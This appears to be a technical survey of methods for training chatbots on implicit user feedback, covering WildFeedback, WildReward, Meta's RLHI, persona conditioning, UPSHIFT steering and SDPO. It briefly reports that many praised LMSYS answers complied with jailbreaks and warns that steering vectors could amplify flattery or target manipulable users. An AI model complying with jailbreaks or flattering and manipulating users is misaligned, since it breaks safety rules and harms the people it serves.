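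Language models make many errors when detecting feedback. Mixtral identified 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, but only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. When the researchers removed the five descriptions and asked only for signs of satisfaction, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched. Asking for a confidence rating didn't help, because the model gave the top rating to more than 96 per cent of its findings. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini, but the model still found only 36 per cent of the feedback when labelling every message in a conversation, and 39 per cent of what it flagged was not feedback.

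Next, the program labels the kind of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use four negative labels: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and explains it, points out an error without explaining it, or asks for clarification. The fifth label is for praise. The hiker explains what is wrong, so the complaint gets the second label. "Great" is praise, although the same message also contains a new request.

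The program then attaches each reaction to an answer, normally the one just before it. The complaint goes to the forty-item list and the praise to the fifteen-item list. This method fails when users comment on an earlier answer. If the hiker had later written that the stove was a good idea after all, the program would have attached the remark to the wrong answer.

To turn the result into training data, the developer can train the model to imitate the praised list or use the two lists as separate good and bad examples. Making pairs for DPO takes more work because both answers must respond to the same request. Jin and colleagues make them by having the model rewrite the rejected answer. Self-distillation methods use the user's follow-up to adjust the model's predictions, without a separate reward model.

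The last step is to filter out feedback that doesn't apply to everyone who makes the same request. In the packing list example, the hiker mentioned the huts only after seeing the first list. If the developer pairs the original request with the short list, the model learns to leave out the tent for everyone, including people who plan to camp. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model decide whether each piece of feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question. Only 47.9 per cent passed. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86 per cent of them. The rejected feedback may still help personalise answers, but it is misleading as general training data.

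WildFeedback is the best-known dataset built this way. Shi and colleagues looked for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. They adapted these from a list that GPT-4 had derived in earlier work from conversations with thumbs ratings, so explicit feedback shaped the rules for finding implicit feedback. GPT-4's agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other.

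For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as "concise and direct answers", then wrote a new answer with instructions to follow the summary and be safe. The new answer became the preferred one and the original the rejected one, which gave 20,281 pairs. The researchers also made on-policy versions, in which the model to be trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Only about half of the preferred answers from these smaller models matched the user's wishes better than the rejected ones, compared with more than 70 per cent of GPT-4's, so the researchers also discarded the on-policy pairs that failed this test.

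GPT-4 also did this checking, but without the summary of the user's wishes, it often favoured the answer that ignored them. Models trained on WildFeedback improved both on general benchmarks and on a test that scores answers against such summaries. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test uses the same kind of summary that produced the training data.

### Gains from feedback and gains from better answers

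Training on logged conversations can improve a model for reasons unrelated to users' reactions. The logs contain hundreds of thousands of answers from capable models, and imitating them helps a weaker model. Zhao and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on raw WildChat conversations, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test questions graded by GPT-4. Meta's chat version of the model, trained with RLHF, scored 6.26 but did better in direct comparisons.

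For their first results, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the untrained ones in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons, but the untrained models had never learned to hold a conversation. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen answers instead, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred it in 75 per cent of comparisons, against 78 per cent for the model trained on praised answers. Most of the gain came from seeing chats, and users' approval added only a few points. Adding answers that users had criticised raised the 78 per cent to 79.

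Liu and colleagues separated these effects more carefully. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to 20,000 logged requests and trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. In the first version, the requests came from random conversations. In the second, they came from conversations where the user had complained, but GPT-4o-mini was given only the original request. In the third, it was also given the first answer and the complaint. If complaints reveal a model's weak spots, the second version should beat the first, and if the content of the complaints is useful, the third should beat the second.

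| Test | Model and log | Random requests | Requests that led to complaints | Same, with the complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna, LMSYS | 28.90 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| WildBench | Mistral, LMSYS | 49.02 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
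| WildBench | Vicuna, WildChat | 28.74 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench | Mistral, WildChat | 56.16 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Showing the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench, whose questions are short, in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the other. On WildBench, a set of longer and more demanding requests from real users, it lowered scores in all four cases, once by almost 20 points. Choosing requests that had led to complaints helped only Vicuna, and only on MT-Bench. The simplest method tried, which encourages answers that users praised and discourages answers they criticised, left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat.

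One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already say clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. For example, a model trained to answer the original packing list request with the short list has learned to act on information that the request didn't contain. Removing complaints that applied to only one user might have reduced the damage, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

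Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) blame the judges for such results. They had two models revise the answers behind 1,000 real complaints. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases when it saw the complaint and 70 per cent when it didn't, and the smaller one in 53 and 26 per cent. The researchers then looked at the cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem. A strong language model acting as judge picked that revision 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

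These figures depend on another language model's judgement of whether a revision fixed the problem, and for real complaints its agreement with human checkers was only 0.24 (kappa). The evidence is firmer for answers in which the researchers had planted an error, where the agreement was 0.81. On those answers, the judging model chose the correct revision 55 per cent of the time for the larger model and 81 per cent for the smaller one.

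Biased judging therefore explains some of the poor results, but probably not all of them. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers. On the LMSYS data, it rated the answers written with the complaint higher in only 19 per cent of cases when its input omitted the complaint. Including the complaint raised the figure to 48 per cent, still just under half.

*Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a workshop paper, concludes that the usefulness of feedback depends largely on the quality of the user's first request. If the question was vague, a complaint about the answer is often evidence only of that vagueness. In the same study, Liu and colleagues scored requests on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. In the LMSYS log, random requests averaged 0.31, those that led to complaints 0.23, and those that led to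 praise 0.18. Many of the praised answers were responses to "jailbreaks", attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users were praising the model for complying. WildChat showed no such pattern, with averages between 0.31 and 0.33.

### A reward model trained on users' reactions

*WildReward* gets better results from WildChat by using users' reactions to train a reward model. The researchers had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the reactions into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. The model had to choose neutral if the evidence was weak.

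They then relabeled neutral messages as positive if they were close to a positive message on the same topic, which added 12,310 examples. They also corrected 572 labels where users had complained because the model rightly refused a request. Finally, they dropped the remaining neutral messages, leaving about 186,000 examples labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

Because single answers don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, *WildReward* trains the reward model to predict whether an answer's label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score adds up the three probabilities:

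$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the conversation together with the answer. If the model gives the forty-item packing list probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 2.4, somewhere between a correction and positive engagement. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

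The researchers compared the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions to eight conventional reward models trained mostly on preference pairs. Each benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the better answer. The table shows results for the larger version and five of the conventional models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
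|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on WildChat reactions, 8B | 86.0 | 78.4 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Athene, 8B | 84.8 | 76.6 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Nemotron, 70B | 93.9 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

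The model trained on users' reactions did best on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is longer or better formatted, and on the PPE questions with objectively correct answers. It did less well on RewardBench and on the PPE questions about human preference. This may mean that users notice errors in polished answers that annotators miss. However, the model is built on Qwen3, which is newer than its competitors' base models, so the difference may not come entirely from the data.

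The benefits carried over to training a chatbot. Llama 3.1 8B's average score across six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6 after DPO training in which the reward model picked the best and worst of eight fresh answers to each request. With ArmoRM picking instead, the average was 60.4. When the researchers collected the answers once before training, instead of drawing new ones from the changing model, the average rose only to 58.6. The reactions came from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a reward model trained on them could score Llama's current answers, which a fixed set of logged examples cannot do.

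The 572 corrected refusals make up only about 0.3 per cent of the data, but they had a large effect. Without the correction, the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy on requests that a model should refuse fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent. However, the correction lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the reward model should rate a helpful answer above a refusal, from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent. Training on users' reactions alone made the reward model rate refusals too low, and adding a small number of corrections made it rate them too high. Someone still had to decide which refusals were justified, because this couldn't be determined from the users' messages.

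Reward models also did consistently better when trained on reactions from ten times as many users, with the number of examples held constant. This supports the argument that a large group of users can teach a model things that a small team of annotators cannot.

### Silence, copying and mouse movements

About 59 per cent of WildChat conversations end after a single answer, so they contain no follow-up. *WildReward* also leaves out neutral reactions, although most users with no complaint give only those. A company can see more than the text, such as whether the user copied the answer, but using such signals raises two statistical problems. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both and proposes a correction.

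The first problem is that a user may like an answer and leave without copying it. If the developer counts every uncopied answer as bad, it will mislabel many good ones. The second problem is that some kinds of answers get more reactions than others. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model trained on copying would therefore learn to score factual answers higher than good conversation.

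Wang and colleagues treat a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$$

$Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to react, and $Y$ is 1 only if both are. This gives four groups: users who like the answer and copy it, users who like it but wouldn't copy it anyway, users who would have copied it had they liked it, and users who neither like it nor would have copied it. The developer can identify only the first group. For an uncopied answer, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

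$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a user likes the answer and $t$ the probability that a user is inclined to react.

Suppose 70 per cent of users like both a factual answer and a friendly chat, but $t$ is 0.8 for the factual answer and 0.1 for the chat. Users then copy the factual answer 56 per cent of the time and the chat 7 per cent. By the formula, an uncopied factual answer has a 32 per cent chance of having been liked, and an uncopied chat has a 68 per cent chance. The method counts them as 32 and 68 per cent good instead of labelling both as bad. It trains one model to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$, and updates these percentages as the estimates change.

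Wang and colleagues prove that the correction removes the bias if the estimated shares are right. These shares are hard to estimate because the log records only how often users copy an answer, which depends on $p$ times $t$. A copying rate of 7 per cent could come from an answer that 70 per cent of users like but few would copy, or from one that only 10 per cent like but most of those would copy. Copying data alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so the method needs further assumptions about how liking and reacting vary from one answer to another.

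Wang and colleagues simulated copying by hiding every negative label and some of the positive ones in three existing preference datasets. Their method learned accurate reward models from the remaining labels, and chatbots trained with those models improved. These experiments do not settle how well the method works with real users, whose reasons for copying may be less regular than in the simulation. In a real product, nobody knows the hidden labels. A developer could check the estimates by asking a random sample of users for ratings, but that would bring back some of the explicit feedback the method is meant to replace.

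Mouse movements and gaze may reveal some of the preferences that users don't state. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded both, using webcams to track gaze, as 59 paid online workers asked 1,336 questions and rated the answers. A reward model given only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent. In DPO training, it raised the average gain in answer quality across eight models from 0.12 to 0.35.

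Mouse movements contributed more than gaze, especially for long answers that workers had to scroll through, while gaze helped more with short ones. The accuracy figure may be somewhat too high because the researchers used all the data to choose the most useful measurements, then tested on parts of that same data. The workers had agreed to be recorded and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. Ordinary users skim, switch windows and leave the mouse where it is, and few would want a chatbot to track their gaze through a webcam.

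## Rewriting answers from users' corrections: Meta's RLHI

Users who complain about an answer often explain what was wrong with it. In Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), the chatbot uses that feedback to write a better answer itself. Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University released the method in September 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It has two versions. In the first, the chatbot revises its answer in line with the user's follow-up, then trains on the original and revised answers as a pair. The second also works when the user gave no feedback. The chatbot writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model ranks them using a persona, a short summary of what that user tends to like.

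### Building a pair from a follow-up

In one WildChat exchange that Jin and colleagues reproduce, a user asked ChatGPT for a 2,000-word essay on how political ideologies influence modern political thinking. The essay was just over 9,400 characters long, probably about 1,500 words. The user replied, "i said 2000 + word". GPT-4o classified this reply as a renewed attempt with feedback, a category that includes about a quarter of user messages in WildChat's longer conversations. The rewriting method uses only messages in this category.

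The model then receives its earlier answer and the follow-up, with instructions to revise the answer. It must not make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that, and it must follow safety guidelines even if the user wants otherwise. It also must not mention the feedback, because the revised answer has to work as a reply to the original request. If the user asked for a longer essay, for example, the longer version becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

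The classification is fairly loose, since GPT-4o gets two of the user's messages but not the answer between them. In another of the published examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a particular world, then asks how the social classes there see the custom. GPT-4o classed the second question as feedback. The rewriting step would therefore treat the first answer as deficient for leaving out social class, although the user may have been satisfied with it and curious about something else.

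Jin and colleagues first kept English-speaking users with three to 100 conversations, dropped conversations of more than ten turns, and used a language model to pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback. The training data for the rewriting method came from 1,268 users. The researchers then used a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score each original answer and its rewrite, and discarded any pair in which the rewrite scored lower.

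They also dropped pairs in which the rejected answer was short or scored below −1, and pairs in which the two scores differed by more than 1. These rules come from earlier work on prompt quality. A poor rejected answer often means that the prompt was unclear, and a large gap often means that people could read the prompt in several ways. If Athene's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that a judge prefers the rewrite. The last rule therefore also removes the pairs in which the user's feedback improved the answer most, as measured by the reward model's scores.

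### What a persona adds to DPO

A language model creates a persona by reading a user's past messages and listing up to five points about how that user likes the assistant to respond. Jin and colleagues found that 84.5 per cent of 5,000 WildChat users preferred serious answers and only 4.9 per cent casual ones, so a persona usually repeats what the majority wants. Users differed more about length, with 49.9 per cent preferring expansive answers and 36.0 per cent concise ones. WildChat has no accounts, so a "user" is presumably an internet address, and one persona may combine the preferences of several people who share it.

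The persona then enters the DPO objective as an extra condition. For user $u$ and example $i$, let $x_{u,i}$ be the conversation up to the answer, $p_u$ the persona, $y^{+}_{u,i}$ the rewrite and $y^{-}_{u,i}$ the original answer. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{u,i}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}_{u,i} \mid x_{u,i}, p_u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}_{u,i} \mid x_{u,i}, p_u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}_{u,i} \mid x_{u,i}, p_u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}_{u,i} \mid x_{u,i}, p_u)}\right)\right]$$

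Jin and colleagues call this quantity a loss but omit the minus sign a loss needs. It is otherwise the standard DPO loss, with every probability also conditioned on $p_u$.

Suppose the persona for the essay's author is "wants long, formal, well-organised texts". Before training, the pair contributes $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the longer essay by 6 and lowers that of the shorter one by 4, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference inside the brackets is 1, and the pair's contribution rises to −0.31. The complaint about the word count is not in the formula and affects training only through the longer essay the model wrote in response.

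If another user asks for the same essay but has a persona that favours brief answers, the model conditions on different text and can learn a different preference. Both users share one set of parameters, so training on one user's conversations can affect the answers the other gets.

Personas only help with lasting preferences. The hiker who saw the packing list and then mentioned sleeping in huts might have a persona that includes "likes short lists", but the model couldn't infer from this that it should leave out the tent.

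### Ranking answers for a known user

Many requests never receive a useful follow-up. For these, Llama writes 64 candidate answers with the persona in its prompt, and Athene scores each one with the persona in its input too. The highest and lowest scorers become the pair:

$$y^{+} = \arg\max_{n \le 64}\, r(y^{(n)} \mid x, p_u), \qquad y^{-} = \arg\min_{n \le 64}\, r(y^{(n)} \mid x, p_u)$$

The policy generates new candidates throughout training, so the data stay on-policy. Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, which lets the policy move far from its starting point.

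In this version, the user supplies only a request and, through earlier conversations, the persona, and doesn't react to any of the 64 answers. The rest is ordinary preference training with an existing reward model, so the choice of reward model is especially important.

### How much of the gain came from users

All the trained models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the main test, Jin and colleagues chose 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations and held back each user's last five. At every turn, the tested model wrote an answer, and OpenAI's o3 judged whether that answer or ChatGPT's original suited the user's persona better, which followed instructions better, and which the user would prefer overall. The researchers tested each model with and without a persona in its prompt. The scores below are the percentages of comparisons that each model won against ChatGPT.

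| Training | Overall | Overall, with persona | Personalisation | Personalisation, with persona | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5 | 31.3 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 30.6 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 47.3 | 52.5 | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 54.9 | 54.6 | 62.5 | 45.5 |
| Generic rewards | 47.9 | 48.4 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 43.3 |
| Persona-based rewards | 51.3 | 52.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 | 46.8 |

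Without personas in the prompt, the rewriting method raised the overall score by 19.5 points. Training on rewrites made without the user's follow-up or the model's earlier answer raised it by 13.8 points, about 70 per cent as much. Including both when rewriting added the other 5.7 points. The ranking method raised the score by 18.8 points, 15.4 from generic rewards and 3.4 from personas. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what a particular user had said or liked.

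The added benefit from users is small enough that chance could explain some of it. The paper reports results separately for opening requests and later turns, which imply that o3 judged roughly 1,700 turns per model. If the turns were independent, a difference of 5.7 points would be more than three standard errors, and 3.4 points would be about two. But turns from the same user are not independent, so the overall benefit of personas is rather uncertain. The effect of personas on personalisation is much clearer, at 8.3 points over generic rewards.

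Feedback helped most with opening requests, raising the score from 47.2 to 57.0, compared with 45.9 to 49.9 on later turns. This fits the idea that the model learned to include things users would otherwise have to ask for. Persona-based rewards made little difference to opening requests (50.3, against 50.6 for generic rewards) but raised the score on later turns from 46.8 to 51.7.

Training on feedback also made the model better at using a persona. Adding a persona to the prompt raised the personalisation score by 7.9 points for the model trained with feedback, 2.1 points for the one trained on rewrites without feedback, and 1.6 points for untrained Llama. The persona slightly lowered instruction following for all five models.

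Jin and colleagues emphasise gains of 24.3 points for personalisation and 22.4 overall. These figures compare the trained model with a persona in its prompt to untrained Llama without one. When both models have personas, the gains are 22.7 and 23.6 points, so giving a persona only to the trained model makes little difference to the results.

The choice of judge is a bigger concern. o3 assessed personalisation using personas produced by the same prompt as the training personas, so a high score may mean only that the model had learned to fit this kind of persona. Automatic judges may also undervalue what feedback adds. In tests with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a judge preferred a strong model's revisions made without feedback 37.8 per cent of the time and those made with feedback 27.2 per cent, although the latter fixed more errors. This bias may be weaker in Meta's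 evaluation, because o3 compared answers to new requests and was given a persona.

Jin and colleagues also recruited ten people, who each rated 50 turns. The raters preferred both methods to untrained Llama, choosing the rewriting method 72.6 per cent of the time and the ranking method 74.0 per cent. They did not compare either method with a version that lacked feedback or personas, so their ratings confirm that the models improved, but only o3's judgments show how much users contributed to that.

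User feedback and personas added very little on standard tests. With a correction for answer length, feedback raised the rewriting method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 34.7 to 35.2 per cent, and its Arena-Hard score from 50.0 to 51.2. Persona-based rewards did about as well as generic ones, with 77.9 per cent against 77.0 on AlpacaEval and 64.3 against 64.4 on Arena-Hard. Without the length correction, personas raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 73.3 to 83.4 per cent, but much of that difference probably came from longer answers.

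### The reward model that did the filtering

Without filtering, the rewriting method gained only 2.5 points on the test with WildChat users and 3.3 on the average of the two standard tests, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 when the researchers filtered the data with a reward model. The main results imply somewhat different gains for the filtered model, 19.5 and 22.1 points without personas in the prompt, but the difference is small compared with the effect of filtering. Jin and colleagues blame the poor unfiltered results on low-quality prompts, harmful feedback, and follow-ups that contradict the original request. Filtering may also help explain why they got better results than Liu and colleagues, whose models did worse on complex requests after learning from answers written using users' complaints.

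The description of the comparison without feedback suggests that this comparison used the same filter. If so, filtered rewrites without feedback gained 13.8 points while unfiltered rewrites with feedback gained 2.5, which means the reward model's filtering helped more than the users' comments did.

Training on a few interactions from each of 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from just ten, and the advantage grew as the researchers added data. *WildReward* found a similar benefit when training reward models. Jin and colleagues also measured the variety of requests in their data and in two annotated datasets, using the average distance between requests in an embedding model, which represents texts as points in space. Their data scored 0.865, compared with 0.848 for HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset. Curated data can therefore be nearly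 as varied in subject as data from real users, even if few annotators produced the judgments.

Jin and colleagues conclude that everyday conversations offer scalable and effective supervision for personalised models. Their case for replacing curated data is weaker because the reward model they used as a filter, Athene, was very probably trained on curated comparisons. Nexusflow's public description of the model, *Llama3-Athene-RM-8B*, says the company fine-tuned it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct but doesn't name the training data. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), four of whom also worked on Athene, describe reward models in general as learning from real or synthetically generated human preferences. It isn't clear how many of Athene's comparisons came from people and how many from other models.

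Meta had also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on annotators' preferences before the RLHI experiments began. The experiments then improved the model with user data, under the control of a reward model that had probably been trained in a similar way. They therefore can't show how well user data would work without the earlier preference training or the reward model.

Athene was also weak at judging some things users complain about. Frick and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers where a program could check which was correct. Athene-RM-8B chose correctly 71 per cent of the time for mathematics, but only 57 per cent for instructions that a program can check. A baseline that uses only length scored 52 per cent on the same instructions. The complaint about the 2,000-word essay concerns this kind of instruction.

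The reward model's score depends on the request, the answer and the persona, but not on the user's follow-up, so the filter may discard a rewrite that fixed what the user complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge picked the corrected answer 87.7 per cent of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72.2 per cent when it could have fixed it only with feedback. If reward models behave similarly, the filter is less reliable for errors that the model needs user feedback to fix.

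### Complaints about answers that users never saw

Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new answers, because they did not want to train a Llama model on text written by ChatGPT. They left the follow-ups unchanged, although users wrote them in response to ChatGPT's answers.

The essay's author objected to a text of about 1,500 words. If Llama's replacement already had 2,100, the rewriting step would have "corrected" a fault that wasn't there. The same can happen with complaints about a wrong fact or a missing section. A general request such as "make them creative", which another user added when asking for summer camp themes, is more likely to fit the replacement too, because it doesn't depend much on the details of the first list. The filter presumably removed some of the mismatched pairs, which may be one reason it helped so much.

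The mathematics experiment used simulated users instead of real ones. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. They turned the first marked error in each solution into a user comment, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and had Llama revise the solution. Training on the resulting pairs raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. It also raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 26.3 to 33.1.

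The simulated users never gave the correct answer, which makes the result more impressive. But they always knew where the first mistake was, because annotators had labeled it. Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a problem wouldn't know that. The experiment also has no comparison with rewrites made without comments, so it doesn't show how much of the 5.3-point gain came from pointing out the errors.

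None of these experiments updated a deployed model and then trained it on users' reactions to its new answers. Jin and colleagues expect such a loop to bring major gains over a fixed dataset. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected corrections from Tencent's live code completion tool. When the tool suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, the system treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the correct completion. A language model then shortens this to the length of a single suggestion, and automatic checks remove unsuitable examples.

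After the model trained on this material, programmers accepted 35.7 per cent of its suggestions, up from 25.7 per cent. The programmers wrote the better answers themselves, so no model had to guess what a complaint meant. Code completion suits this approach because programmers have to make the code work, whereas someone who dislikes an essay may give up on it. Dong and colleagues also trimmed the examples so that users could check each suggestion in seconds, which may have raised the acceptance rate even where the code was no better.

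### Other ways to store a user's preferences

RLHI compresses everything a user has written into at most five points, using a model with no special training for the task. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam (2026) instead trains a model to write useful summaries. Responses that drew on these summaries won 72 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o's default responses. Users can also read and correct a text summary.

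*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small catalogue of personas that many users can share. For everyday requests, the personas determine whether the tone is warm or impersonal and whether the answer is concise or thorough. Each persona has its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an unchanged language model. During training, a critic model explains how each answer should change to fit the persona, and answers that need no change have no effect on the adapter. A separate classifier, the router, reads each new request and chooses which adapters to use.

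If someone wants a warm, concise answer, the system combines the adapters for those two personas and partly subtracts their opposites. For example, the warm and concise adapters might each get a weight of 0.75, and the impersonal and thorough ones −0.25 each. In a tutoring experiment, the router used simulated students' replies as feedback and could switch between direct explanation and guiding questions during the conversation. The method fitted the stated preferences better than persona prompts did, according to model judges. All the feedback came from language models, so the results don't show how well the method works with vague or contradictory comments from real people.

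Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do without both the summary and the training. As a language model writes, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. UPSHIFT compares the hidden states for the first answer in a conversation with those for a later answer that takes the user's feedback into account. It averages the difference over all of the user's conversations:

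$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,\text{after}} - h_{s,\text{first}}\big), \qquad \tilde{z} = z + \alpha v_u$$

Here $S$ is the number of conversations, $h$ the hidden state for an answer, and $v_u$ the user's steering vector. When the user asks something new, the program adds a small multiple $\alpha$ of this vector to the model's hidden state $z$ as the model writes.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and a user twice asked for more detail, once about tax and once about gardening. If the differences were $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, their average would be $(3, 0)$, which keeps what the conversations have in common and cancels what is specific to tax or gardening. With real conversations the cancellation is only approximate. If a user wants detail about tax but brevity about gardening, the preference itself may cancel out.

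Wang and colleagues tested the method with 40 simulated users created from public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations of four rounds, and the researchers then tested the steering vectors on ten new topics per user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the same user's profile in its prompt, compared the answers. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The best setting raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 for the smaller of two Qwen3 models and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger. Under the standard Elo formula, gaps of this size mean winning about 80 per cent of direct comparisons.

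To check whether the vectors were personal, the researchers also steered the model with other users' vectors. A user's own vector scored 32 to 72 Elo points higher on the smaller model and 37 to 105 points higher on the larger one. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains come from user-specific preferences. But these differences are much smaller than the total gains of about 240 and 250 points, which suggests that another user's vector would have brought much of the same improvement, perhaps because many of the simulated users asked for similar changes. The exact share is uncertain, since the check covered only five of the 40 users.

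LinkedIn profiles describe people's careers but not how they like a chatbot to answer. A language model therefore had to guess the simulated users' preferences, such as what an accountant would want, and the judge used the same information. Real accountants may disagree with one another more than the simulated ones do.

Wang and colleagues warn that users may prefer flattery or unjustified confidence, and a steering vector would strengthen those preferences along with harmless ones. Adapting to individual users can also help a model single out those who are susceptible to manipulation. UPSHIFT needs direct access to a model's hidden states, so outsiders can't apply it to models they can reach only through a text interface. Developers may also have to recompute every user's vector each time they update the model.

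## Learning from the next message without a reward model

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) describe Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO shows the model the user's next message and has it rescore the answer it already gave, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training then raises or lowers each token's probability according to whether the message raised or lowered its score. Meta's RLHI, by contrast, has the model write a better answer and uses a reward model to discard bad rewrites. SDPO needs neither the rewrite nor the reward model. The researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, released the method in March 2026 and published it at the ICML conference that year.

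SDPO relies on chat models' existing ability to use feedback within a conversation. If a user says that a draft is too formal, the model can usually write a more relaxed one, but the correction doesn't carry over to later conversations. SDPO is meant to train the correction into the model's parameters. Ordinary distillation trains a small "student" model to copy the predictions of a stronger "teacher". In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is that its prompt contains the user's follow-up message.

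### Scoring one answer twice

Let $x$ be the conversation up to the answer, $y$ the answer, $y_i$ its $i$-th token and $o$ the follow-up. The program first records the probability the model gave each token when it wrote the answer. It then adds $o$ to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message that should guide the answer, and computes the probability of the same tokens again. The learning signal for each token, called its advantage, is the change in log-probability:

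$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the token $y_i$ without the follow-up and $q_i$ its probability with it. Both also depend on the tokens before $y_i$, written $y_{<i}$.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

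| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.70 | 0.07 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

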